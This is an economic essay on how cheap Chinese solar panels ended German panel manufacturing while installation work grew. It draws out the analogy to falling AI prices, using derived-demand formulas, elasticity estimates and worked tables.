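# Cheap solar panels, lost factories and new installation jobs: the German case as an analogy for AI

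## The German solar episode and the argument drawn from it

Solar panel manufacturing was one of Germany's best-known industries in the 2000s. Most German panel makers closed in the 2010s, after Chinese manufacturers learned to make panels far more cheaply. The people who work in German solar today mostly plan, install and maintain systems built around imported panels. One argument drawn from this episode is that if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes cheap as suddenly as panels did, the firms that make it may suffer while the work of putting it to use expands.

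The German solar boom began with the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which from April 2000 gave owners of new solar systems a feed-in tariff, a fixed price for each unit of electricity they sent to the grid, for 20 years. A 1991 law had already obliged grid companies to buy renewable power, but at a price that moved with average electricity revenues. Fingerhut and Wink (2026), in *Beschäftigung in den erneuerbaren Energien*, a history of German renewable energy jobs, stress how much the certainty of a fixed price mattered to investors and manufacturers. By 2007 Germany made up 47 percent of the world solar market, according to figures from the consultancy Solarbuzz reported by NS Energy. That year the German firm Q-Cells overtook Japan's Sharp as the world's largest maker of solar cells, with output of nearly 400 megawatts (MW), according to Doe (2008) in *Explosive growth reshuffles Top 10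 solar ranking*.

Chinese manufacturers were growing faster. According to Solarbuzz, their share of world cell production rose from 20 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2007. By 2011 they were producing far more panels than the market could absorb, while the German government was cutting the tariff for new systems. German manufacturers, including Q-Cells, began to fail, and installations slumped. Installations later recovered to record levels, but German manufacturing did not recover, and Fingerhut and Wink date the effective end of the country's mass production of panels to 2024.

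In the usual short account, given by Fortune (2026), Germany pioneered solar, cheaper Chinese products bankrupted several manufacturers, and most panels now come from China. This account omits the tariff cuts and the slump in installations, both of which matter to an analogy with AI. It also slightly overstates the strength of German manufacturing, since Germany led more in buying panels than in making them. Q-Cells led the world in 2007 with only about 12 percent of global cell output. In 2010 Europe accounted for 80 percent of world demand for solar but no more than 19 percent of production capacity at any stage of manufacture, according to *Herstellung von Photovoltaikanlagen in der EU benötigt integrierte Industriestrategie*, a report from the German economic institute DIW (Deletombe and Neuhoff, 2026).

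### From silicon to the roof

A solar panel starts as ordinary industrial silicon. Factories purify it into polysilicon, which takes a great deal of electricity, capital and know-how. They melt the polysilicon, let it solidify slowly into a cylindrical crystal called an ingot, and saw the ingot into thin slices called wafers. Chemical and physical treatment turns each wafer into a cell, the part that generates electricity. Finally, they join the cells into a weatherproof panel, known technically as a module. Module assembly takes less know-how and money than any earlier stage, so it is the easiest for a newcomer to enter.

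China now dominates every stage of production. HKUST's *Global Supply Chain Report* (2025) puts its share at about 85 percent of panel production and over 90 percent of the earlier stages. According to Deletombe and Neuhoff, the European Union could still produce enough polysilicon in 2025 for 26 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of panels per year, all from one German company. It could produce no ingots or wafers, and only 2 GW of cells and 10.8 GW of modules per year. The European module plants therefore depend largely on Chinese wafers.

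A panel is one component of a solar system, which also needs mounting frames, cables, a grid connection and an inverter to convert the panel's direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. Somebody has to design the system, get the permits, install and wire it, and maintain it for decades. Even when a panel is shipped from Jiangsu to Hamburg, most of this work has to be done at the building in Hamburg.

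Germany kept some solar manufacturing as well as services. Wirth (2025), in *Recent Facts about Photovoltaics in Germany*, a fact sheet from the solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, notes that German inverter makers and the polysilicon producer Wacker still hold notable shares of the world market. Germany lost almost all of its production in the stages between polysilicon and inverters, from the wafer to the module.

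The panel is also the part whose price fell most. By Wirth's figures, panel prices dropped 90 percent between 2010 and 2020 after inflation. Complete systems have become about 70 percent cheaper since 2006, but much of their cost comes from other parts and services. In large German projects today, panels account for 34.5 percent of the investment, other hardware for 33.2 percent and installation for 15.3 percent, with the remainder going mainly to margins, financing, design and permits. Halving panel prices again would therefore cut the cost of a large solar park by about 17 percent.

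Jobs are split between manufacturing and installation even more unevenly than costs. Wirth cites an estimate that factories with the capacity to make 10 GW of panels a year, from ingot to module, employ about 7,500 people full time. Installing 10 GW takes around 46,500, on 2018 figures. *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 2022, gives a higher manufacturing figure of 1,300 jobs per gigawatt, or 13,000 for the same output. Even on that estimate, installation employs more than three times as many people as manufacturing. Much of the solar analogy's appeal comes from this ratio, since a country could apparently give up the factories and keep most of the jobs. But installation jobs last only as long as people keep ordering new systems, and in some years orders in Germany mostly stopped.

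### Complements, substitutes and two kinds of deflation

A deflationary technology shock is a fast, large fall in the price of a good, caused by cheaper ways of making it. The price of international phone calls fell this way when they moved onto the internet. Such a shock helps industries that sell complements, which people use together with the good, and hurts those that sell substitutes, which people use instead of it. When flights get cheaper, for example, demand rises for hotel rooms at the destination and falls for night trains.

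In Germany, installation was a complement to cheap Chinese panels, while German panels were an almost perfect substitute, since a homeowner has little reason to care where a panel comes from. A less obvious substitute was the solar thermal collector, which heats water instead of generating electricity. Collectors and panels compete for the same roof space, and Fingerhut and Wink think this competition is probably an important reason why investment in collectors has more than halved since 2023.

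Better technology seems to explain most of the fall in panel prices. The IEA credits Chinese industrial policy with economies of scale and steady innovation that helped cut costs by more than 80 percent. But panels sold in Europe in 2025 for between 0.06 and 0.12 euros per watt, while the estimates that Deletombe and Neuhoff cite put the cost of making one at about 0.18 euros per watt in China and 0.28 in Germany. Technology cannot explain prices below every producer's cost, but a glut can, and in 2024 the world's module factories produced only about half of what they could have. The savings from better manufacturing should therefore last, but part of the price drop reflects losses that manufacturers cannot sustain indefinitely.

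Economists normally use "deflation" for a fall in prices across the whole economy, in which wages and profits tend to fall too and debts become harder to repay. In an essay, Margulius calls solar and AI the two biggest deflationary forces on the planet, but uses the word for a fall in the price of a single good, with the printing press and cheap steel as earlier examples. When a single good gets cheaper, incomes elsewhere need not fall, and buyers have money left over to spend on more of that good, on its complements or on something unrelated.

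German electricity bills show how narrow such a fall can be. By Wirth's figures, new large solar plants produce power for roughly 4 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, yet a typical household paid 39.8 cents in 2025, because its bill also covers the grid, taxes and levies, and power from other sources. In both kinds of deflation, though, people who expect lower prices put off buying. Wirth calls this the "deflation effect" and treats it as one reason solar needed guaranteed tariffs, which gave homeowners a reason to buy panels now even if they expected them to be cheaper next year.

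### The argument about AI

No single author seems to have published the full comparison, in which German panel makers stand for the losers from cheap AI and German installers for the winners, but several writers have published parts of it. The closest is bturtel's blog post *Flooding the AI Frontier*, which likens Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to China's subsidised manufacturing, including solar. It describes the models as a bargain for everyone who uses AI and a problem for the American companies that spend billions developing it, but does not mention Germany or installers. *The smart second mover*, by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, focuses on the users of AI and does not mention solar. It argues that if AI becomes a commodity, the firms and industries that integrate it best may capture the value, so Europe should concentrate on using AI instead of racing to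 build it.

Put together and stated as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. When the price of a good collapses, producers who cannot match the new price go under, however good their product is.
2. The finished product that contains the good becomes affordable to many more people.
3. Those people buy it, and total demand grows by a lot.
4. Every additional purchase requires work that the cheap good cannot do, so that work grows too, possibly by more than the factories lost.
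5. AI is now going through a price collapse of this kind.
6. Therefore the work that surrounds AI will grow.

This argument is close to what textbooks predict when an input gets cheaper, and *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) applies the same predictions to AI: people use more of the input and find new uses for it, its substitutes may lose value, and its complements may gain value. The paper reports that some of this is already happening, for instance in teams that generate large batches of code suggestions overnight because each draft costs almost nothing. The changes in the value of substitutes and complements are only possibilities, however, and the German record helps to show how uncertain they are.

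The claim that producers fail is the best supported of the six, and it holds well beyond solar. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* looks at railroads, electricity, telecoms and airlines and concludes that the companies that built the capacity rarely kept the value they created. In the German case, however, feed-in tariff cuts hit manufacturers at the same time as the Chinese panels, so the price collapse does not explain all of the failures. Much of the factory work also moved to China instead of disappearing. By the IEA's count, China has added more than 300,000 solar manufacturing jobs since 2011.

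Rooftop solar also quite clearly became more affordable. Fingerhut and Wink report that a rooftop system cost about 5,000 euros per kilowatt in 2006 and about 2,000 in 2011. Germany now relies on this cheap equipment. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, judges that the country can hardly meet its climate targets in the short and medium term without Chinese clean technology.

German demand weakens the argument, because cheaper panels alone did not keep installations growing through the 2010s. Germany added 7.6 GW in 2012 but an average of only 1.9 GW a year from 2013 to 2018, while panels kept getting cheaper. Wirth blames successive versions of the law, which tried to promote and restrain solar at once, for example by capping yearly growth. Additions then rose to about 16.9 GW in 2024, after the government had raised its targets and the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.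 A defender of the analogy can answer that the boom of the 2020s would have been unaffordable at 2006 panel prices. That seems right, but it means only that cheap panels were necessary for the growth, whose timing still depended on politics and energy prices.

Solar employment fell after 2023 even though Germany installed more capacity in both 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, so jobs did not follow demand as closely as the argument requires.

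German data cannot show whether AI is going through the same kind of price collapse. That depends on AI prices and on whether sellers are passing on lower costs or selling at a loss. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) describes a price war that could leave the leading AI companies without lasting pricing power, unless cheaper AI brings in vastly more demand. OpenAI is betting that demand will grow that much. There are some signs of such demand. a16z, a venture capital firm with a stake in the answer, repeats a Google executive's remark that Google's seven-year-old AI chips are still in constant use.

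Solar data also cannot settle whether cheaper AI will mean more work for people. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy that imports AI and simulates a fall in the import price. If AI and workers are assumed to be complements, employment in registered firms rises at once and wages rise sharply. If they are assumed to be substitutes, the lower price displaces workers. The modeller has to choose between these assumptions before running the simulation, and solar data cannot inform that choice because solar panels have never been able to do an installer's job.

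## How panel prices fell and German manufacturers failed

Solar panels have become cheaper along what economists call an experience curve: each time the total output of all panels ever made doubles, the price falls by roughly the same percentage. ITRPV (2026), a roadmap for the solar industry from the German engineering association VDMA, puts the fall at 26 percent per doubling for the years 1976 to 2025. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, arrive at 26.7 percent. As a formula, the curve is

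P = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, P is the price at that point, and P₀ and Q₀ are the starting values. A 26 percent fall per doubling means that b is about 0.43, because 2^(−0.43) is about 0.74.

By ITRPV's count, manufacturers had shipped a total of 3.1 GW of panels by the end of 2003 and 3,178 GW by the end of 2025, about a thousand times as much, or ten doublings. If the price falls 26 percent with each doubling, a panel that cost 100 euros at the start should cost about 5 euros at the end, after inflation (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Earlier solar studies found an average fall of about 20 percent per doubling, according to a review cited in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017). At that rate, the same panel would still cost 11 euros.

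The curve is a correlation. While output grew, factories also got bigger, each watt needed less silicon, and commercial panels went from converting about 17 percent of sunlight to nearly 25 percent in the past ten years alone. The curve also doesn't explain why the cheapest panels came from China when so many of the buyers were German.

### From shortage to glut

Prices also fell faster in the 2010s than the learning curve implies. At 26 percent per doubling of cumulative output, the 90 percent fall between 2010 and 2020 would have required nearly eight doublings, or a 200-fold increase. Output doubled only ten times from 2003 to 2025, and many of those doublings came before 2010 or after 2020. Prices fell faster than the curve partly because they had been too high to begin with.

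For much of the 2000s, buyers wanted more solar panels than factories could make. Governments kept changing their support for renewable energy, and demand grew faster than planned. Climate Policy Initiative's *Survey of Photovoltaic Industry and Policy in Germany and China* (2011) finds that solar system prices in Germany fell only slightly between 2003 and 2008, although installations rose sharply, because scarcity let sellers charge more. Purified silicon was especially scarce. Fischer (2012) recounts that its price soared around 2008, then collapsed once Chinese producers broke into a market that a few international companies had controlled.

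Panel prices also fell between January 2008 and January 2010, by 33 percent for German panels and 48 percent for Chinese panels sold in Germany. Manufacturers with high costs could make money during the shortage, so the boom had probably hidden how uncompetitive some German factories were.

Fischer noted in April 2012 that companies were still building factories despite huge overcapacity, and that the market was hard to predict because investors rushed to install panels before each cut in German tariffs. With too many factories competing for orders, prices depended less on what a panel cost to make than on how long manufacturers could bear losses.

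### What made Chinese panels cheaper

Complete production lines that make very good panels have been available "off the shelf" for years, according to Wirth (2026), in *Aktuelle Fakten zur Photovoltaik in Deutschland*, the German edition of the Fraunhofer fact sheet. A newcomer to the industry therefore did not have to invent much. German companies were among the main sellers of these lines. Around 2009 the country had more than 100 makers of solar manufacturing equipment, many with a background in semiconductors, glass or optics, and they sold 2.4 billion euros' worth in 2008. China had more of the panel factories, but Germany supplied more of the machines inside them, according to Climate Policy Initiative. Chinese engineering firms then learned to build many of these machines too, at a fraction of the price.

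Chinese manufacturers could also borrow cheaply. *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing* (Goodrich, Powell and colleagues, 2013) covers fifteen debt deals, worth more than 3.3 billion dollars, that ten Chinese manufacturers made between 2008 and early 2012. The average interest rate was slightly below inflation, while three American manufacturers paid 1.7 percent above inflation over the same period. Chinese provincial governments also provided cheap land, free factory space and subsidised electricity.

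The money went into very large factories. Fingerhut and Wink report that around 2011 and 2012, the big Chinese manufacturers could each make about 1.8 to 2.5 GW of panels a year, while the larger European sites were often closer to 0.5 GW. A bigger factory gets better prices from suppliers and uses its machines more of the time.

Goodrich and colleagues tried to measure how much each of these advantages was worth. They modelled a 2 GW factory in China and a 500 MW factory in the United States in the first half of 2012, using the same technology, and calculated the lowest price at which each could sell panels and still earn investors an adequate return. The answer was 0.91 dollars per watt in China and 1.19 in the United States, a gap of 0.28 dollars or 23 percent. It breaks down as follows, with negative numbers for Chinese disadvantages:

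| Source of the cost difference | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|
| Cheaper labour | 0.07 |
| Higher inflation and costlier share capital | −0.08 |
| Cheap land, factory space and electricity | 0.04 |
| Lower taxes | 0.01 |
| Cheaper loans | 0.01 |
| Larger factory | 0.08 |
| Cheaper materials from local suppliers | 0.06 |
| Cheaper Chinese machines | 0.09 |

In this model, size and suppliers account for 82 percent of the net advantage and direct subsidies for 18 percent. Low wages saved money, but other costs of doing business in China cancelled the saving. Wirth also considers wages a minor factor, because the factories are highly automated.

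The comparison calls for caution because it uses an American factory. A German one would have faced different wages, taxes and electricity prices, although the difference in size was about the same. More importantly, size is hard to separate from subsidy, because a 2 GW factory takes a great deal of capital, and in China state-owned, state-controlled or other domestic banks make more than 98 percent of loans. Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that access to capital had a large indirect effect on the size of factories. The 18 percent is therefore better read as a minimum for the Chinese state's contribution.

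### The German failures

Solon, the first German solar company to list its shares, was one of the earliest to fail. It had sales of 815 million euros in 2008 and filed for bankruptcy in 2011. A buyer from the United Arab Emirates ran parts of the company until 2014, when it closed the last German sites, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

Q-Cells filed for insolvency in April 2012, after a profit of 18.9 million euros in 2010 turned into a loss of 846 million in 2011, the German broadcaster DW reported. It failed even though about 60 percent of the cells it produced in 2011 came from its factories in Malaysia, according to pv magazine's *Q.CELLS publishes annual results for 2011*. In August 2012 the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha agreed to buy Q-Cells for 40 million euros and keep 1,250 of its 1,550 employees, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Korean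 Solar Giant Hanwha Saves Troubled Q-Cells* (2012). Sovello, another cell maker, stopped production the same month and laid off 1,000 people, according to DW's *Sovello stops production* (2012).

Bosch, an engineering group with far more money than these specialists, also left the solar business. It had entered in 2008 and announced its exit in March 2013, after losing about a billion euros in the previous year alone. In an interview reprinted by Evertiq, chief executive Volkmar Denner said Bosch had cut its manufacturing costs significantly in 2012, but prices had fallen by up to 40 percent. He put the total loss at 2.4 billion euros, with about 3,000 jobs affected.

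Eurofound counted 10,196 jobs in German solar manufacturing in early 2012 and 5,973 a year later, a fall of 41 percent. These counts cover only factory jobs. Climate Policy Initiative puts employment in the German solar industry at more than 57,000 around 2009, so the workers who made cells and panels were probably a small part of it even before the crash. German revenue from solar systems and components fell further, though over a longer period, from 13.3 billion euros in 2011 to 3.3 billion in 2014, according to official statistics cited by Fingerhut and Wink. Some of that decline reflects lower prices rather than fewer sales.

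SolarWorld responded to the crisis by expanding. In November 2013 it announced that it would buy Bosch's plants in the eastern town of Arnstadt, which would make it the first German solar company able to produce more than 1 GW a year, according to DW's *Going gigawatt* (2013). The largest Chinese manufacturers had been about twice that size a year or two earlier. SolarWorld lost 92 million euros in 2016 and announced its insolvency in May 2017, according to DW's *Solarworld to file for insolvency* (2017). Investors from Qatar rescued part of the business, but by March 2018 it was insolvent again. DW's *Germany's Solarworld files for bankruptcy* (2018) reports that it then had about 600 employees, down from about 3,300 a year earlier.

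From 2021, the Swiss company Meyer Burger and the Dresden company Solarwatt made one more attempt to build up panel production in eastern Germany. Meyer Burger's plant in Freiberg, where SolarWorld had also made panels, could produce 1.4 GW a year. The company idled it in early 2024 and planned to close it for good at the end of April, cutting 400 jobs, according to S&P Global (2024). Solarwatt announced that it would stop production in Dresden by the end of August, as Eurofound's *Solarwatt, Closure in Germany* (2024) records. These two closures explain why Fingerhut and Wink date the end of German mass production to 2024.

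Sources disagree about when Meyer Burger stopped producing in Germany, apparently because it closed in stages. Eurofound's factsheet on Solarwatt gives March 2024, which fits the panel plant in Freiberg. But when the company's German subsidiaries filed for insolvency in mid-2025, it still had 331 employees at a cell factory in Thalheim and 289 at an engineering site in Hohenstein-Ernstthal, according to Evertiq's *Meyer Burger files for insolvency for German subsidiaries* (2025). Both sites ceased operations on 1 September 2025, after administrators failed to find an investor, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss solar firm Meyer Burger ceases operations at German sites*. Suppliers also went out of business. In November 2025, the search for a buyer for Europe's last solar glass maker, in Brandenburg, failed and 220 people lost their jobs, according to Eurofound's *Glasmanufaktur Brandenburg, Bankruptcy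 in Germany* (2025).

### Survivors in Germany and losses in China

The polysilicon producer Wacker survived in a part of the industry that was much harder to enter. According to Climate Policy Initiative, Chinese companies could not simply buy the technology for making polysilicon, so Chinese researchers spent several years developing their own. This gave Wacker time but not permanent protection. By 2009 China already had more capacity in polysilicon than in the later stages of production.

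Cheap panels brought German inverter makers more potential customers, because a solar system needs an inverter wherever its panels come from. Fingerhut and Wink report that inverter exports still help support German solar employment. But cheap panels did not guarantee inverter makers success. According to DW, Siemens stopped making solar inverters before it gave up the rest of its solar business.

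The companies that sold machines to panel makers did well while the factory boom lasted. DW's *German solar industry shakeout* (2012) reports that Centrotherm, one of the best known, then went from a profit of 75.4 million euros in 2010 to a loss of 19.8 million in 2011. Its customers were in trouble, and Chinese competitors were learning to make the same equipment. Wirth writes that German machine builders were the next to lose jobs after the cell and panel makers.

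Overcapacity later hurt Chinese manufacturers too. According to S&P Global, the world's factories could make more than 1,000 GW of panels in 2023, about twice what customers installed. LONGi, one of the largest Chinese producers, announced in March 2024 that it would cut 5 percent of its workforce. An S&P analyst expected many smaller companies to disappear and even some leading ones to face severe difficulties. According to ITRPV, capacity had reached about 1,460 GW by the end of 2025, while manufacturers shipped 706 GW that year. Prices rose by about a cent in 2025, to $0.09 per watt, after Chinese regulators intervened.

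Estimates cited by Deletombe and Neuhoff suggest that panels cost about 0.18 euros per watt to make in China. At that cost, a company selling them in Europe in 2025 for 0.12 euros per watt, the top of the price range, lost roughly 60 million euros on every gigawatt. Companies with lower costs would have lost less. Still, the manufacturers that won the market from Germany have struggled to make money there, which complicates any analogy that casts the makers of cheap AI as either winners or losers.

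### What was to blame

SolarWorld's founder, Frank Asbeck, attributed the company's failure to illegal Chinese dumping, meaning sales at artificially low prices to drive out competitors, but German commentators held him responsible. A *Handelsblatt* journalist cited in *Last major German solar cell maker surrenders to Chinese competition* (Wettengel, 2017) argues that the company should have moved into storage and intelligent energy systems instead of mass-producing a product that anyone could make.

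Bad management can explain why SolarWorld bought more factories in 2013, but it explains the whole industry's failure less convincingly, because companies that made different choices also failed. Q-Cells had moved much of its production to Malaysia, and Bosch spent heavily and cut costs. Solarwatt turned to complete energy systems after closing its factory, much as the *Handelsblatt* journalist had recommended to SolarWorld, but within months it was planning to cut 400 jobs and keep 350.

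Chinese government support was clearly important, but mostly because it helped manufacturers grow so large. Cheap land and tax breaks alone would not have produced a 23 percent cost advantage. Dumping seems more plausible as an explanation for the second round of closures, because by then panels were selling for less than they cost to make, even in China.

Others blamed the German government for cutting subsidies. In April 2012 the Green politician Hans-Josef Fell called the cuts drastic and wanted the government to strengthen the home market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Germany's solar woes dim the promise of green jobs*. The timing does not fit this explanation well. Solon, Q-Cells and Sovello all failed in 2011 or 2012, and Germany still installed 7.6 GW in 2012. Meyer Burger and Solarwatt closed their panel factories in 2024, when installations were at a record, so German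 manufacturers evidently could fail even when the home market was booming. The cuts probably made recovery harder, and Wirth attributes the end of some European component production to falling regional demand.

German companies had also invested too much. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2012 that their capacity was almost twice market demand. The economist Ulrich Blum blamed unrealistic expectations about subsidies around the world, and advised German companies to leave the mass market to countries with cheaper labour. Gerhard Stryi-Hipp of Fraunhofer ISE disagreed, arguing that labour was a small part of the cost and that one or two large German companies could still compete through economies of scale. The cost estimates support Stryi-Hipp on labour. But SolarWorld then tried to become such a company and failed, so Blum's advice turned out better than his reason for it.

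Wirth puts more weight on German industrial policy. The feed-in tariff paid for solar electricity regardless of who made the panels, and Germany had nothing comparable to keep its factories competitive. Since Europe bought far more panels than it made, its subsidies helped pay for the growth of Chinese factories. According to Goodrich and colleagues, China produced 63 percent of the panels shipped worldwide in 2011 but installed only 9 percent. Germany did offer manufacturers investment grants and fund research, but Grau, Huo and Neuhoff (2012) argue in *Survey of photovoltaic industry and policy in Germany and China* that investment support in both Germany and China did too little to encourage innovation.

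This seems to best explain why German companies stayed too small once the price war had begun, but more innovation might not have saved them. Fraunhofer developed a cell design called TOPCon in 2013. It has since become the market standard, and most large-scale production is in China. S&P Global quotes an industry adviser who says that European manufacturers had no money to switch to it.

Matching China's support would also have been expensive, and still would be. Wirth cites an estimate that panels from a fully European supply chain would cost 10.3 cents per watt more than Chinese ones, making them about twice as expensive. At the 17 GW that Germany installed in 2025, the difference would be roughly 1.75 billion euros a year. Wirth expects falling production costs and rising freight costs to improve Germany's position in the long run. In 2013, Goodrich and colleagues thought new technology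 could equalize American and Chinese costs and encourage manufacturers to build closer to their customers, but Germany's last large panel factories have since closed.

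## When a cheaper input creates work for people who use it

The cheap panels that ruined German manufacturers also made solar systems cheaper to build. That should help installers, since more people can afford a system, but a cheaper input doesn't always help the people who work with it. When mechanical excavators got cheaper, builders could afford to dig more but needed fewer people with shovels.

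Economists treat this as a question of derived demand, because employers want labour only when customers want what it helps to make. Alfred Marshall worked out four rules of derived demand in the 19th century, and John Hicks turned them into a formula in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). *Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a modern version that covers how the price of one input affects demand for another.

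### Two effects of a cheaper panel

Suppose a solar system consists only of panels and labour, and panels make up a share s of its cost. Installers compete, so they pass any saving on to the customer. Wages stay the same, and twice as many panels and workers produce twice as many systems. Now the panel price falls by 1 percent.

1. The cost of a system falls by s percent. If panels are 60 percent of the cost, for example, the system gets 0.6 percent cheaper.
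2. Customers buy more systems. The price elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent, so sales rise by s × η percent. If each system takes as much work as before, the demand for labour rises by the same percentage. This is the scale effect.
3. Producers use more panels and less labour in each system. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of panels to labour rises when panels get 1 percent cheaper. Labour per system falls by s × σ percent. This is the substitution effect.
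4. Total labour therefore changes by s × η − s × σ percent.

For the third step, let k and l be the percentage changes in panels and labour per system. Each system must produce as much electricity as before, so the extra panels must exactly make up for the reduction in labour, which means s × k + (1 − s) × l = 0. The definition of σ gives k − l = σ. Solving the two equations gives l = −s × σ.

For a small change in the panel price in either direction, the result is

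% change in labour = s(σ − η) × % change in panel price

When the price falls, the last term is negative, so labour gains only if η is larger than σ, meaning that customers respond to the lower price more strongly than producers do. The cost share s changes the size of the effect but cannot reverse it.

This also means nobody can tell from the technology alone whether a cheaper machine will reduce employment. Even excavators could create work for people with shovels if cheaper digging led to enough new construction. The increase in construction would have to be very large, because an excavator can do most of what a person with a shovel does.

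### The solar case in numbers

The value of σ is close to zero because extra solar panels can replace almost none of an installer's work. For example, someone still has to wire the system to the grid. But σ may not be exactly zero, since a designer can add a few cheap panels on a badly oriented part of the roof instead of spending hours on the best layout.

With σ = 0, each system requires a fixed amount of labour, so total labour grows in proportion to sales. The size of the increase depends on the panels' share of the system's cost. Suppose a system initially costs 1, panels make up 60 percent of that cost, and η is 2. Halving the panel price cuts the system's cost to 0.7, and sales and installation labour both rise to 0.7^(−2), or 2.04, times their original levels. If the panels were free, the system would cost 0.4 and labour would rise to 6.25 times its original level.

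If panels make up 20 percent of the cost of a system, halving their price cuts the total cost by 10 percent. Labour then rises by only 23 percent, and it would rise by 56 percent if panels were free. So installers gain less from free panels when panels are 20 percent of the cost than from half-price panels when they are 60 percent.

The elasticity of 2 is only an assumption, and published estimates for home solar vary widely. *Hurdles and steps* (Gillingham and Tsvetanov, 2019) gives one of the lowest, based on about 5,000 systems in Connecticut between 2008 and 2014. Installers may charge more when demand is strong, so simply comparing prices with sales would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The study instead used price differences caused by roofers' wages and by state incentives paid to installers, which change the cost of a system but should not change how much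 homeowners want one. It found an elasticity of 0.65, so a 10 percent price cut would raise sales by about 6.5 percent. It also cites two California studies, one with an estimate of about 0.4 for changes in rebates and the other with an estimate of 1.2.

Other estimates are much higher. Houde and Wang (2024), in *The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War*, cite a range of 1.6 to 4.7 for California and about 6.3 for Flanders in Belgium. Their own estimate of about 4.3 isn't comparable, because it measures how demand for a single product responds to its price. That response is stronger than for solar as a whole, because customers can switch to a competitor's system.

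The table repeats the example with these estimates. Each number shows installation labour as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity (η) | 60% share, panel price halved | 60% share, panels free | 20% share, panel price halved | 20% share, panels free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (California, rebates) | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 0.65 (Connecticut) | 1.26 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 (California) | 1.53 | 3.00 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
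| 1.6 (California, low end of range) | 1.77 | 4.33 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 2 (illustrative) | 2.04 | 6.25 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| 4.7 (California, high end of range) | 5.35 | 74 | 1.64 | 2.85 |
| 6.3 (Flanders) | 9.46 | 321 | 1.94 | 4.08 |

The largest numbers are unrealistic, since a country would run out of roofs long before it installed 321 times as much solar. Researchers estimate elasticities from much smaller price changes, and customers may not keep responding at the same rate to larger ones. The right-hand columns are more believable because they involve smaller changes in system cost.

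Installers gain in every row, because any positive elasticity is enough when σ is zero, but the size of the gain depends on the elasticity. At a 20 percent share, halving the panel price could raise installation work by 4 percent or nearly double it.

German data do not narrow this down much. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) analysed home systems of up to 15 kW registered between 2012 and 2021. Its estimate of how strongly homeowners reacted to each 1,000 euros, multiplied by the average price of 11,274 euros, implies an elasticity of about 5, but the margin of error runs from about zero to 11.

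American tariffs test the same reasoning in reverse, because they made panels more expensive. Houde and Wang modeled the US home solar market using data on installations between 2012 and 2018. In their simulation, demand was 24.7 percent higher without the tariffs on Chinese panels. The tariffs helped American panel makers only slightly and hurt American installers a lot. The direction of the effect fits the formula, but its exact size depends on the assumption that the tariffs applied at their full official rates, and some Chinese companies found ways around them.

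### Why each price cut helps less

As panels get cheaper, they make up less of a system's cost, so each further halving of their price saves less. In the table below, panels start at 60 percent of the cost and their price halves four times, again with σ = 0 and η = 2.

| Panel price | Cost of a system | Panel share of cost | Installation labour | Increase from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
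| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 | |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 43% | 2.04 | 104% |
| 1/4 | 0.55 | 27% | 3.31 | 62% |
| 1/8 | 0.48 | 16% | 4.43 | 34% |
| 1/16 | 0.44 | 9% | 5.22 | 18% |

Chirinko and Mallick (2011) point out in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* that Hicks's derivation treated cost shares as constant, although they depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ). As an input gets cheaper, its share of costs shrinks if σ is below 1, as it is for panels and installers, stays the same if σ is exactly 1, and grows if σ is above 1. If σ is above 1 and also larger than the elasticity of product demand (η), each further price cut reduces demand for workers by more than the last.

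Panels already make up a small share of the cost of a solar system in Germany. Wirth put it at about a fifth of investment costs in May 2026, with a higher share for large solar parks than for small roofs. The figure in an August 2025 edition of the same fact sheet was about a third. Panel prices barely moved in between, so most of the difference is probably a revised estimate. If panels are a fifth of the cost, even free panels would make a system only about 20 percent cheaper.

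Panels' share of a system's price can also stay almost the same while panels get much cheaper. In the United States, panels made up 17.9 percent of the price of a home system in 2012 and 15.5 percent in 2018, according to figures that Houde and Wang use. Panel prices fell sharply over those years, so the rest of the system must have become cheaper nearly as fast. Gerarden (2022) also notes in *Demanding Innovation* that mounting hardware, inverters and installation got cheaper.

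If panels make up 20 percent of the cost of a solar installation, cutting all the other costs by 1 percent saves the customer four times as much as cutting the cost of panels by 1 percent. Faster permits or cheaper inverters may therefore bring installers more orders than another price war between panel factories.

### The Jevons and Baumol effects

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheap steam power was worth using for many more things. The Jevons effect is this tendency of total use to rise when something becomes cheaper to use. It is the scale effect, s × η, in the formula. If η is large, a lower price leads to many more solar systems, and so to many more panels.

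People sometimes cite the Jevons effect as a reason to expect more jobs, but it implies only more use of the thing that got cheaper. Whether workers benefit also depends on how easily the cheaper input can replace their labor (σ). Solar installers benefit because every additional system needs someone to install it. If installation were fully automated, total use might grow just as fast without creating any work for installers.

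Greater use of a cheaper input also doesn't necessarily bring its makers more revenue. With σ = 0, spending on panels rises after a small price cut only if s × η is greater than 1. In the worked example, halving the panel price gives installers more work at both a 60 percent and a 20 percent share, but the effect on panel makers' revenue differs. At a 60 percent share, they sell 2.04 times as many panels at half the price, so their revenue is almost unchanged. At a 20 percent share, they sell only 1.23 times as many, and revenue falls by 38 percent.

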